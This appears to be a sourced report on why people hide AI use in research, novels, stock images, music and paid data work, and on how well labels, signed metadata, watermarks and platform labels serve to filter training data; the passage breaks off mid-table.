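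Declarations are much more common in computer science. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found AI statements in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. Some may only be declarations that no AI was used, so the share admitting use could be lower. Computer scientists need publications for their careers as much as biologists do, yet far more of them included a statement, so career rewards alone can't explain the lack of statements in other fields. Computer scientists may expect a smaller penalty for admitting AI use because their field is more comfortable with AI.

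### Why they keep quiet

People commonly leave AI use undeclared because they fear a penalty, find the rules unclear, don't want to make the effort of declaring it, or think their use was too minor to mention. Only the fear of a penalty depends on human work being rewarded more, so the other reasons would remain even if audiences valued human and AI work equally.

The most detailed breakdown of reasons comes from a survey of 158 researchers who study eating disorders. Linardon, Thomas and colleagues (2025) report in *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* that 110 of the researchers had used AI for research and 75 of those had not disclosed it. The 75 could choose several reasons for not disclosing it.

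| Kind of reason | Answer | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor use | The use seemed too minor to disclose | 60% |
| Minor use | Disclosure did not seem necessary | 56% |
| Unclear rules | Unsure how or where to disclose | 19% |
| No rule | The journal, conference or funder did not require it | 17% |
| Fear of a penalty | Concern about how others would see it | 16% |
| Oversight | Did not consider it until after publication | 3% |

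By this count, fear played a part in about one case in six, though the sample is small and self-selected. Six people had nothing to declare because they had not yet published anything that involved AI. For many of the others, the use may really have been minor, since proofreading was by far the most common task.

Avi Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers across Europe in responsible AI use, lists fear first among the reasons researchers don't disclose using AI. He writes in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that they worry a single editor or reviewer who dislikes AI will recommend rejection. They also complain about unclear rules and extra work, and some don't notice the AI features built into their ordinary software. One early-career researcher doesn't disclose using AI for any task he could have done himself.

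Staiman is relying on his memory of conversations, and he owns a company that sells services to academic authors. But the company gives him evidence that a questionnaire can't, because its customers increasingly ask it to remove traces of AI from their texts. Unclear rules don't explain why anyone would pay for that. Staiman says they are afraid that a detector will flag the text or an editor will recognize the use of AI.

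The kinds of AI use that authors declare also suggest that fear leads people to leave some uses out. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that about 80% of the authors who disclosed AI use in a small sample mentioned proofreading and editing, and only about 3.5% mentioned generating text, a ratio of about 23 to 1. But in a survey discussed in the same paper, 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for drafting, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. If people left out only what seemed minor, declarations would mostly describe heavy use.

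The two samples differ, and an author may sincerely call a complete rewrite "editing". But authors also have a good reason to be selective about what they disclose. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) notes that more than 90% of the academics in Nature's survey accepted AI for editing and translation in at least some circumstances, but disagreed more about text generation. An author who declares proofreading is therefore admitting to something that most colleagues accept.

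Unclear rules are also an obstacle to disclosure. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that only 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a policy on disclosing AI use. They also examined the policies of four major computing societies, none of which explained what details a disclosure statement should contain. When they asked 109 researchers which uses call for disclosure, the answers varied widely. On average, respondents thought authors should usually disclose AI-generated hypotheses and sometimes disclose AI drafting, but rarely need to disclose AI editing for readability.

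Even people who support disclosing AI use may not think it is their job. In *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research* (2025), 63% of the scholars surveyed thought disclosure was necessary, but few did it, and most saw it as more the responsibility of institutions than of individuals.

Some novelists give a different reason, that readers have no right to know. One of BookBub's respondents called AI use "no one's business" and pointed out that many authors don't disclose a ghostwriter either. Such an author might stay silent even if an AI label carried no penalty, but would still have to answer if a publisher or retailer asked.

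### Books that publishers and agents dropped

Publishers ask authors whether they used AI, and a doubtful answer can end a deal. In July 2026, Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at a university in Dallas, had a two-book deal with Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan. Fourteen publishers had bid. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), an essay on AI suspicion in publishing, gives the reported price as $2.4 million, while *Jerry Falade Debut Novel Cancelled After $2m Deal Collapses* (Foster, 2026) gives it as $2 million.

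On July 29, Falade's agents at Europa Content withdrew the first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Marc Gerald, the agent who had championed it, said the agency had questioned Falade about AI while selling the book and could no longer substantiate what it had been told. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. According to SmarterArticles, nobody said that a machine wrote the book. Falade says the story, characters, scenes, humor, structure and voice are his own, and he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages from the book's development.

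Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien lost two publishers. His novel *C'était ça ou mourir* dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, in October 2026 after accusations of AI use and separate plagiarism claims. Orélien denied using AI in the novel but admitted plagiarizing passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid AI dispute* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing software to novelists and publishes news about AI in publishing.

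Orélien's publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, at first kept selling the book. Orélien began gathering evidence that he had not used AI but then gave up, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026). Boréal cut ties with him after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. The publisher acknowledged that it could not establish exactly how AI was used and that there may never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026).

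Such markers can show that an AI program handled a file, but not whether it wrote the sentences or corrected the spelling. In The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), the news agency AFP nevertheless reported that Boréal had confirmed the accusation. The German publisher Rowohlt then canceled its edition, planned for spring 2027. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), Rowohlt said it did this because undisclosed AI use undermines authorship, so it objected to the missing declaration as well as to the AI.

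Kathryn O'Connor Mertens has also faced accusations of using AI to write the novel *Wild Horse Country*, which an agent reportedly dropped. Mertens denies using AI and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove she wrote the book herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

An unproven accusation of AI use can do lasting damage. Earlier in 2026, the publisher Hachette canceled Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use, though Ballard denied writing it with AI. In the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026), a researcher who studies reading culture predicts that the scandal will taint the book and its author regardless of the truth. In *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, the literary scout Kelly Farber describes "witch hunts" in the industry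 and wants agents to agree on a common approach.

These disputes became public because someone questioned a book with money or prestige attached. Writers whose AI use goes unnoticed never appear in the news, and neither do innocent writers who lose small contracts. Since about a fifth of the self-published novels in the audit contained substantial AI text, the known disputes are probably a tiny and unusual fraction of all cases, and we can't use them to estimate how often authors lie or how often accusers are wrong.

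These cases show how severe the penalty can be. In the economic model's example, a creator who was caught kept 80% of what the work would have been worth with an honest label, but Falade lost the whole deal over an unresolved doubt. If being caught wipes out a book's entire value, and an honest label would lower that value by only 6.2%, hiding AI use pays only when the chance of being caught is below about 6%, rather than the 25% in the model's example.

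A major publisher might refuse a largely machine-written novel, partly because it could not secure the copyright. An author who has already produced such a book would lose the deal by telling the truth but might keep it by lying. Harsher treatment of people who get caught may discourage authors from using AI, but it gives those who have already used it little reason to admit it.

### A novelist who recommends silence

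Coral Hart is the pseudonym of a South African novelist who has published 371 books since February 2025 with the help of AI. She told AFP that she has sold more than a million books by her own estimate and earned more than $1 million so far in 2026. Entangled Text, citing a Guardian interview, reports that she advises other authors who use AI not to disclose it.

Hart's reason for not telling readers about her use of AI closely fits the disclosure penalty. Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* reports from a New York Times interview that she keeps quiet because "there's still a strong stigma around the technology". She has also faced abuse for speaking publicly, telling AFP that she has received tens of thousands of hate messages and several death threats. AFP notes that few authors who use AI are willing to show their faces.

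Hart may not be breaking any retailer's rules, because she says she discloses her use of AI whenever a sales platform requires it. But Amazon doesn't show those disclosures to readers, so someone who buys one of her books there for a training corpus sees only a human name.

She also publishes under 21 other names, according to Entangled Text. If she is caught hiding AI use under one name, she can abandon it and continue under the others. Concealment is therefore much less risky for her than for a traditional novelist like Falade, who may lose a career if caught.

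Her method also makes the books harder to recognize as AI-generated. Hart supplies the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and AI drafts and revises the whole book. A human proofreader then rewrites some passages and fixes any "AI tells that have slipped through". This may make the books more pleasant to read, but it also removes some of the evidence that a detector or an attentive editor would rely on.

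Elizabeth Ann West, another publisher of AI-generated novels, says that such books sell "just fine" if nobody knows about the AI. Her company, Future Fiction Press, discloses AI use on its Amazon pages, according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*, so she may have seen the difference in her own sales, but the quotation includes no figures.

Both have something to sell. Hart has trained several hundred people in her method and is about to launch software for AI authors, so stories of easy sales are good advertising. She is still the best available example of an author who conceals AI use for the reason the economic models assume, but she is only one author, and an unusually outspoken one.

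### Drafts as proof, and labels for human work

Because copyright depends on human authorship, authors usually have to promise in their publishing contracts that the work is their own, and their agents repeat that promise to the publishers who bid. Repeating the promise doesn't help once someone doubts it, so Falade and Mertens both offered drafts and notes as evidence.

Drafts are better evidence than a statement because honest authors produce them as they write, while a dishonest author has to fabricate them. But drafts are getting easier to fake. An AI agent can write a rough version of a chapter and revise it ten times, and anyone can copy generated text into a notebook by hand. A document history that records months of small edits, or messages to friends who can confirm them, would take more work to fake.

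Requiring drafts also penalizes honest writers who delete old versions or write straight through in a single file. And because the drafts stay with the author, a company that licenses the finished novel for training doesn't get the evidence that a person wrote it.

The Authors Guild, the American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" certification mark in January 2025. An author registers a book on the Guild's website and signs an agreement that a person wrote the text, and can then use the logo on the cover. The rules allow spelling and grammar tools. The Guild lists certified books in a public database, but it relies on the author's word. It can act against false claims mainly through trademark law, because it owns the logo.

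In Britain, a company called Books by People certifies publishers instead of individual authors. It asks them about their editorial practices and checks a sample of their titles. An outsider therefore has some chance of noticing a problem, but the company will catch AI use that the publisher missed only if its checks on the text are good enough.

A database of certified books would appeal to anyone building a corpus of human writing, but its accuracy depends on who applies. In Carnevale's experiment, people gave no extra credit to an employee who avoided AI on principle. If readers treat books the same way, authors gain little from the mark, and dishonest ones have no strong reason to claim it. If readers or AI companies started paying more for certified books, the mark would become worth faking, and a signed promise would no longer be enough. The Guild could test its scheme by running a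 detector over certified books and comparing the results with those for similar uncertified books.

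## Marketplaces that sell human-made material: stock images, music and paid data work

Like the Authors Guild, stock-image libraries, streaming services and companies that hire people to produce data mostly rely on suppliers to say how a work was made. Many of them also sell to AI developers or train their own models, so an item falsely presented as human-made can go straight into training data.

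Adobe Stock is the best-documented example. Contributors upload photographs, illustrations, vector graphics and videos, and earn a royalty when customers pay to use them. Adobe also trains its image generator, Firefly, mainly on this library.

### What Adobe asks contributors to declare

Adobe accepts AI-generated work, but its *Submit generative AI content* page requires contributors to tick a box marked "Created using generative AI tools" for anything made "in whole or in part" with such tools. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* describe the minor edits that are exempt. A photographer has to tick the box after using AI in Photoshop to add a person or an animal, or to recolor the main subject, but not after using it to extend the background or remove a passer-by. The rules therefore allow a photograph with a large generated background to go unlabeled.

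Adobe can remove items that break these rules and close the contributor's account. But labeled AI items earn royalties in the same way as other content, according to Adobe's *Generative AI FAQ*.

Customers can exclude items labeled as AI-generated from their searches, so contributors who disclose AI use lose sales to customers who use that filter. Unlabeled AI items still appear in those customers' results.

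A generated forest is easier to pass off as a photograph than a generated portrait, because stock libraries normally require a signed release from any recognizable person in a commercial photograph. In *Two updates for submitting generative AI content* (2023), Adobe announced a second checkbox that lets contributors certify that the people in an AI image are fictional. Someone who passes off a generated portrait as a photograph can't tick that box and would have to fake a signature.

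The same update let contributors file photorealistic AI images as photos. Previously, they had to file them as illustrations. Since July 2023, customers and corpus builders have therefore no longer been able to exclude AI images by selecting only "photos".

### How fast the labeled images grew

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer who blogs about the business, has tracked the number of labeled AI images since 2023. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* reports his figures. *Image Market* (Bauernschmitt, 2026), a study of the German picture trade, gives a newer count, taken from Adobe's search page on March 9, 2026. The April 2024 figures in the table come from Bloomberg, and some of the numbers for other works are calculated from the reported percentages.

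| Date | Labeled AI items | Other items | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8.5 million | about 330 million | 2.5% |
| April 2024 | 57 million | about 350 million | 14% |
| April 2025 | 313 million | 342 million | 48% |
| March 2026 | 432.5 million | 461.9 million | 48% |

Adobe told PetaPixel that it disputed Kneschke's percentage, but the later count from its own site gives the same share.

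Growth in the number of images labeled as AI-generated has slowed. In January and February 2025, Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI images a month. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the labeled total rose by about 11 million a month. In May 2025, Adobe limited how much each contributor could upload, based on their past acceptance rate, sales and other factors, which probably explains much of the slowdown. But growth would also slow if more contributors stopped labeling their AI images.

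The number of other items barely changed for two years and then rose by 120 million in 11 months. This jump is more likely to come from a difference in what was counted than from hidden AI images, which would also be in this group. Kneschke counted images, while Bauernschmitt recorded every result that Adobe's search returned, which may include videos and other formats.

### The AI images in Firefly's training data

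When Adobe launched Firefly in 2023, it called the model "commercially safe" because it had been trained mainly on licensed Adobe Stock images, whereas rivals such as Midjourney had scraped pictures from the web. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (April 12, 2024) reported that Firefly's training data also included AI-generated images, some made with those rivals' tools. Adobe had never made this clear in its many presentations and posts about the training data.

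Adobe trained its Firefly image generator partly on pictures that contributors had made with Midjourney and other generators and uploaded to Adobe Stock. Adobe said such pictures made up only about 5% of the training images, according to Shibu in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*. Contributors had to declare that they had used AI, but not which generator.

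That 5% lies between the AI share of the library in May 2023 (2.5%) and April 2024 (14%). It is roughly what one would expect if Adobe had trained on whatever was in the library in late 2023 without trying to exclude AI images.

Adobe knew that Firefly's training data included AI images. Some employees had objected to using them from early in Firefly's development. iMore quotes another employee, who wrote that AI images improved the training data and that "we decided to include this content for the commercially released version of Firefly."

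Contributors had labeled the reported 5% as AI-generated and Adobe chose to keep it, so the case isn't evidence that dishonest contributors contaminated a training corpus. It shows that honest labels keep AI images out of a corpus only if the builder removes the labeled images. Any unlabeled AI images in the library would have been in addition to the 5%, and Adobe could not have counted them.

Firefly's customers weren't told that its training data included AI-generated images. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), said Adobe doesn't have to reveal what it trains on as long as it doesn't mislead consumers. But she thought using AI images undermined the claim that Firefly differed from its competitors. Midjourney's terms also prohibit using its images to train other AI models, according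 to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

Adobe also paid for the AI images. It gives a bonus to contributors whose work trained Firefly. For the second bonus, announced in 2024, the amount for still images depended on how many of a contributor's images were approved between June 3, 2023 and June 2, 2024, and how often customers had licensed them. AI-generated items from the same period counted if Adobe had used them for training.

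Contributors therefore did not need to hide their use of AI to get the bonus. But the bonus gave them a reason to upload many images, which is much easier with an image generator than with a camera. Chaimanowong's warning about paying for training data by volume applies here even though nobody lied.

### Unlabeled images on Adobe Stock

Adobe said in the same 2024 announcement that it had tripled its moderation team and had reclassified or removed more than 100,000 items after wider audits of its library. That equals about 0.2% of the 57 million images labeled as AI at the time. It isn't a count of unlabeled AI images, because the audits also enforced other rules, such as a ban on titles that present an AI image as a picture of a news event.

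Most other evidence comes from customers on Adobe's support forum. In *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use*, Al Yonder (2025) describes downloading ten preview clips for an environmental documentary series that couldn't use generative AI. At least three turned out on closer inspection to be AI-generated, and they had nearly gone into the finished program. The clips weren't a random sample, since they came from one person's searches, and even if they had been, the true share of AI clips could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

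Customers also complain about vector graphics, which are drawings stored as editable lines and shapes. In the forum thread *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), one customer describes AI pictures converted to vectors with automatic tracing software. Another says the filter for excluding AI misses many items that are clearly AI-generated. In the German thread *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* (2025), a photographer makes the same complaint about photos.

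These customers could be wrong about particular images, and Adobe doesn't always say publicly whether they were right. In *Is a stock image based on AI?*, markd85962784 (2026) asked in August about a suspicious picture. An Adobe community manager confirmed that it wasn't tagged as AI and passed the report on for review. The picture soon disappeared from the site, but ten days later the customer still didn't know whether AI had made it. A forum volunteer replied that mislabeled items were a private matter between Adobe and the contributor.

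Another volunteer told Al Yonder that Adobe checks every item, rejects some human work by mistake, and blocks contributors who repeatedly submit unlabeled AI images. If that is right, the effort to catch dishonest contributors also harms some honest photographers.

Bauernschmitt's survey gives a rough idea of how often AI images are published unnoticed. In early 2026, 23.6% of 225 picture buyers at German newspapers, magazines, advertising agencies and other publishers said they or their publication had at some point unintentionally published AI images or video, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The increase is small enough to be chance, and the share of people who have ever done something tends to rise over time anyway. The survey didn't cover where the pictures came from, so some may have come from social media or press offices. It also misses cases that buyers never noticed, since those buyers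 would have answered no.

### Libraries that refuse AI images

Getty Images and Shutterstock, two of Adobe's main competitors, don't accept AI-generated work from contributors. Bauernschmitt's March 2026 counts show how much the three libraries now differ.

| Library | AI work from contributors | Total items | Labeled AI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | Accepted with a label | 894.4 million | 432.5 million (48%) |
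| Shutterstock | Refused | 542.9 million | 9.1 million (1.7%) |
| Getty Images | Refused | 273.3 million | none |

Shutterstock adds images from its own AI generator to its library but refuses AI images from contributors. Its *Content Policy Updates* gives two reasons. Shutterstock holds that nobody can claim individual ownership of an AI image, and it usually can't verify which model made one, so it can't pay the artists whose work trained that model. Pond5, a Shutterstock company, has the same rule for similar reasons.

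Shutterstock's own system produces the images it labels as AI, so their origin is well documented, and the label is stronger evidence than a contributor's declaration. But buyers still have to rely on the contributor's honesty and the company's checks for assurance that an unlabeled image is human-made.

Getty has gone further in making human origin a selling point. It began refusing AI images in 2022, and Gizmodo's *Getty Says ‘No’ to AI-Generated Images* attributes the decision to fear of copyright trouble. By July 2026, Getty Images (2026) was advertising "AI-free" pictures to individual subscribers. It also offers an image generator built on its creative library. In PYMNTS's *Inside Getty Images’ GenAI Transformation Strategy*, the company calls that library a "clean dataset" because it excludes AI content.

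Getty depends on its inspectors to keep AI images out of its library. A research manager says in Campaigns & Elections' *Getty Images’ Answer to AI Slop?*, which reads as promotion for the company, that Getty uses both automated and human checks. Chris Dwyer, Getty's head of creative for Asia-Pacific, told Buaya (2025) in *Our library is free of AI* that skilled inspectors review every submission. He also said that the line between AI and human images is blurring and that "it's really hard to identify" which is which. Getty's count of zero therefore covers only images labeled as AI, which its policy bans, and would miss any passed off as human-made.

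Getty's promise also stops applying once a customer downloads a picture. Juniper (2026), in *“Always AI-free” says iStock*, points out that Getty's cheaper brand, iStock, promises that humans made every image but encourages customers to alter the images with AI. Once a customer publishes an altered picture, a web crawler may collect it as an ordinary stock photograph.

A ban also stops contributors from selling AI images honestly on the site. On Adobe Stock, they can label AI images and earn normal royalties from customers who don't filter them out. On Getty, they have to hide the AI or sell elsewhere. A ban keeps most AI images out, so Adobe's rule probably brings in far more of them. But a larger share of Adobe's should be labeled, since any AI image that gets past a ban's inspectors is undeclared.

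Nobody has published a comparison of how many unlabeled AI images the three libraries contain. A researcher could make one by running the same detector on random samples of unlabeled images from each.

### Music

Streaming services receive far more AI-generated material than their listeners hear. The French service Deezer has run a detector on its uploads since the beginning of 2025. The number of fully AI-generated tracks it receives each day rose from about 10,000 then to 60,000 in January 2026 and 75,000 in April, according to We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. By October it was nearly 90,000, and more than half of all uploads on peak days, Wendel (2026) reports for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

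AI tracks get only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Across the whole catalog, 8% of streams were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. These figures suggest that genuine listening to AI tracks makes up around 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, and that AI tracks account for at most about a third of the streaming fraud on the service.

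Most of this fraud has little to do with the disclosure penalty. Streaming services pool subscription and advertising money and share it out according to the number of plays. A fraudster can use AI to make thousands of tracks cheaply, upload them, and have bots play each one a few times so that no single track attracts attention. Because the plays come from bots, the fraudster doesn't need to convince listeners that a person made the music. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a guilty plea in a scheme that used hundreds of thousands of AI songs.

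Some AI music does reach real people. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that about 57% of the 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. In a survey across eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

The two figures describe different people, and one AI track in a library of hundreds is enough for a person to count. Detector errors could also matter a great deal. If a person has 500 human-made tracks and the detector wrongly flags one track in 1,000, there is a 39% chance it will flag at least one of them. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the chance is about 5%. The 57% is therefore hard to interpret without the detector's false positive rate. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its detector to other companies.

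Deezer uses its detector to label AI tracks, without waiting for artists to declare them. It excludes the tracks it detects from recommendations and editorial playlists, withholds royalties for fraudulent streams, and plans to let users remove AI music from their searches before the end of 2026. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had streamed for six months. To avoid these penalties, an uploader has to fool the detector, not just leave the AI use undeclared.

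However, the detector identifies only fully AI-generated music. In Deezer's survey, 80% of people also wanted labels on music that artists made with some help from AI. A service would probably have to ask artists whether they used AI, and those who answered honestly could lose listeners.

Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned AI music in 2026, according to We Rave You. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would show AI credits supplied by artists through their labels or distributors, using an industry format. Disclosure is voluntary, so a missing credit is weak evidence that a track was made without AI.

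We Rave You reports that Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks, but Venable gives a similar figure for spam tracks on another platform. Spam doesn't have to be AI-generated, so the Spotify figure is better evidence of bulk uploading than of undeclared AI music.

Dance music producers have begun to publicly accuse one another of using AI, as readers and agents have done with novels. *AI生成音楽が新規アップロードの50%超え、Deezerが摘発強化 EDM界では告発文化も拡大* (久遠, 2026) reports that Max Harris and Nihil Young called out tracks they believed other people had made with Suno, a music generator. Young reported an attempted hack and harassment afterwards.

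For someone assembling a music corpus, popularity is a useful clue to whether a track is human-made. A developer who collected every new upload to Deezer on a peak day would get more AI music than human music, but choosing tracks in proportion to genuine plays would reduce the AI share to less than 1%. It would also leave out most unknown human musicians.

### People paid to produce data

AI developers also buy human work directly, paying contractors to write sample answers for a chatbot, correct its mistakes, or choose the better of two replies. Academic researchers hire people through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to label text and answer surveys. These workers are often paid by the task, so they earn more per hour if they paste the task into a chatbot.

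Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West published an early study of crowd workers' use of language models in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize the abstracts of medical papers, recorded keystrokes to see who pasted in text, and trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and chatbots are especially good at summarizing, so the figure can't be applied to crowd work in general.

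The same researchers then tested ways to prevent this in a study published in Communications of the ACM in 2025. About 30% of workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention AI. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut that share by about half.

Many of the workers who used AI had probably not meant to deceive anyone, since a request and a small obstacle were enough to stop them. The rest used it even though the researchers had asked them not to. When workers were asked not to use AI, their summaries contained fewer of the important terms from the abstracts, so a buyer who checks only quality could end up favoring the workers who cheat.

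Survey answers have the same problem. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that 34% of participants from a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The true figure may be higher, since some people may not have admitted it. The researchers also found that AI answers were more alike and more positive than human answers collected before ChatGPT. Undeclared AI use could therefore make public opinion look more uniform than it is.

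Later in 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes whole surveys without human help. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless respondents and bots. Westwood estimated that each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human respondent typically earns $1.50. The experiment showed that someone could profit from faking survey answers on a large scale, but it didn't measure how many people do.

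Contractors for AI companies matter most for training data, but there is much less evidence about them. In June 2025, the magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from Scale AI, which supplies training data. The documents described spam in a project for Google in 2023 and 2024, including ChatGPT-generated reasoning that contractors had submitted. Scale disputed the report and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents show that some contractors submitted AI text as their own, but not how much of it ended up in a model.

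AI text in a paid set of expert answers could matter more than the same amount of AI text on the web, because the set may contain only thousands of answers, compared with billions of pages in a web corpus. The developer also pays for these answers to get something its models can't already produce.

### What buyers pay for human material

Prices vary too much by medium to compare easily. Adobe has paid contributors between $2.62 and $7.25 per minute of video recorded to train its video generator, according to Shibu. An hour of footage would earn roughly $157 to $435. Shutterstock pays contributors through a fund when it licenses their work to AI developers such as OpenAI, and made the first payments at the end of 2022. It doesn't accept AI images from contributors, so a contributor who passes them off as human-made could collect a share of money meant for human artists.

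In late 2024, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per book for a three-year license to train a technology company's model, with the publisher keeping another $2,500. For an 80,000-word book, the full $5,000 comes to about six cents a word, while a language model can generate that many words for a few dollars. The deal covered older nonfiction, which is less likely to be AI-written. A similar offer for new self-published books would attract people selling AI-written ones.

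News publishers have negotiated much larger sums for whole archives. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with its owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A reporter who uses AI for an article gains almost nothing from such a contract. The reporter's incentive to hide the AI use comes from the newsroom, but the AI developer still receives the article along with everything else the publisher supplies.

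The people with the most reliably human work are often unwilling to license it for AI training. In Bauernschmitt's survey, only 2.9% of 243 full-time photographers licensed their pictures for this use, and 5.3% planned to. Two of 20 German picture agencies did so. The 12 agencies that disclosed the size of their collections had 20.7 million images, of which 3,050 were AI-generated. Developers who want human photographs have little access to some of the cleanest collections, and more access to large libraries where anyone can apply to upload.

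## Labels, metadata, watermarks and dates as data filters

A developer who can't get a collection known to be human-made has to filter a mixed one. The obvious way is to discard anything that provenance signals, such as declarations, signed metadata, watermarks and dates, mark as AI-generated. How well this works depends largely on who controls each signal and whether they gain by withholding, removing or faking it.

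### What declarations leave out

A supplier's declaration of AI use is the easiest signal to filter on and also the easiest to withhold, because the supplier both writes it and bears the penalty for disclosure. In the model by Wu, Zhang and Mehra, AI users disclose when a label would hardly hurt their work and conceal when they gain more by staying silent. Declared items are therefore a poor sample of all AI content, and a developer who studied them would learn mostly about items such as product diagrams and weather reports, where a label does little harm.

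Platform labels also miss many deepfakes on social media. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by hand. They found some by searching for news topics such as "flood" and "war", and others by searching for AI terms such as "madewithai". The news searches returned 43 deepfakes, meaning fabricated images or videos that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of these (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Labels were generally much more common on posts found with AI terms.

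The researchers can't say why. People who mention AI in a caption may declare it more often or strip hidden marks from the file less often, or the caption itself may trigger the platform's label. The sample also misses the most convincing fakes, because the researchers counted a post as AI only if they saw clear signs. Five posts they had judged unclear or genuine turned out to have an AI label.

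### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are the leading standard for signed metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the specification, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how it works. A camera or program writes a manifest, a list of statements about where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. It binds the manifest to the file cryptographically, typically with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do. It then signs the manifest with a digital certificate that identifies the signer. Anyone can check the signature and recalculate the hash, and a mismatch reveals tampering.

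Leica released the first consumer camera that attaches content credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. Adobe's Creative Cloud programs and several image generators also attach them.

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard guarantees only that checking software can detect changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file. Software can exclude other parts from the check, and someone could alter those without causing a mismatch. The standard was not designed to establish that the content is authentic, so a valid signature does not prove that it is. For example, a person who used a signing camera to photograph an AI picture on a screen would get valid credentials for a real photograph.

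Faking credentials takes some effort, but a screenshot removes them, and so do most uploads. Someone who wants to sell an AI image as a photograph has a reason to remove them, while an honest user has no particular reason to. Filtering out every file whose credentials name an AI generator would therefore catch mainly images that nobody tried to disguise. A developer could instead keep only files with credentials from a camera, which would be much safer but would exclude nearly every photograph ever taken.

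### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. One published method for text uses the previous word and a secret key to split the vocabulary randomly into two halves, then nudges the model toward words from one of them. It makes a new split for every word, so the text reads normally. Anyone with the key can recreate the splits and count the words from the favored halves. A person writing 400 words would pick about 200 from those halves, give or take 10. The chance of a person picking 240 or more is about one in 30,000. Having another model rewrite the text would bring the count back toward 200.

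In images and video, Google's SynthID watermark is a pattern in the picture itself that Google's tools can read. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 files with ten AI tools and found SynthID in output from Google's Gemini, OpenAI and the video company Runway. They uploaded the files to the four platforms and downloaded them where they could. Most of the metadata was gone, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect had survived.

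Each model's maker decides whether to watermark its output and who can check for the watermark. The maker has little to gain from faking a watermark, and can use it to keep the model's output out of its next training corpus. A competitor can filter out that output only if the maker gives it access to a checking tool that can handle millions of files. Dishonest suppliers can avoid watermarks by using a model without one, and anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can usually turn the watermark off.

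### What platforms keep

Many developers collect images from the social media platforms where people post them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, lists nine platforms that look for digital marks from AI tools, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms for *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them (33%). *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports Indicator's repeat of the test in March 2026, with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files in September 2026 and checked for labels 24 hours later.

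| Platform | Labeled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labeled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
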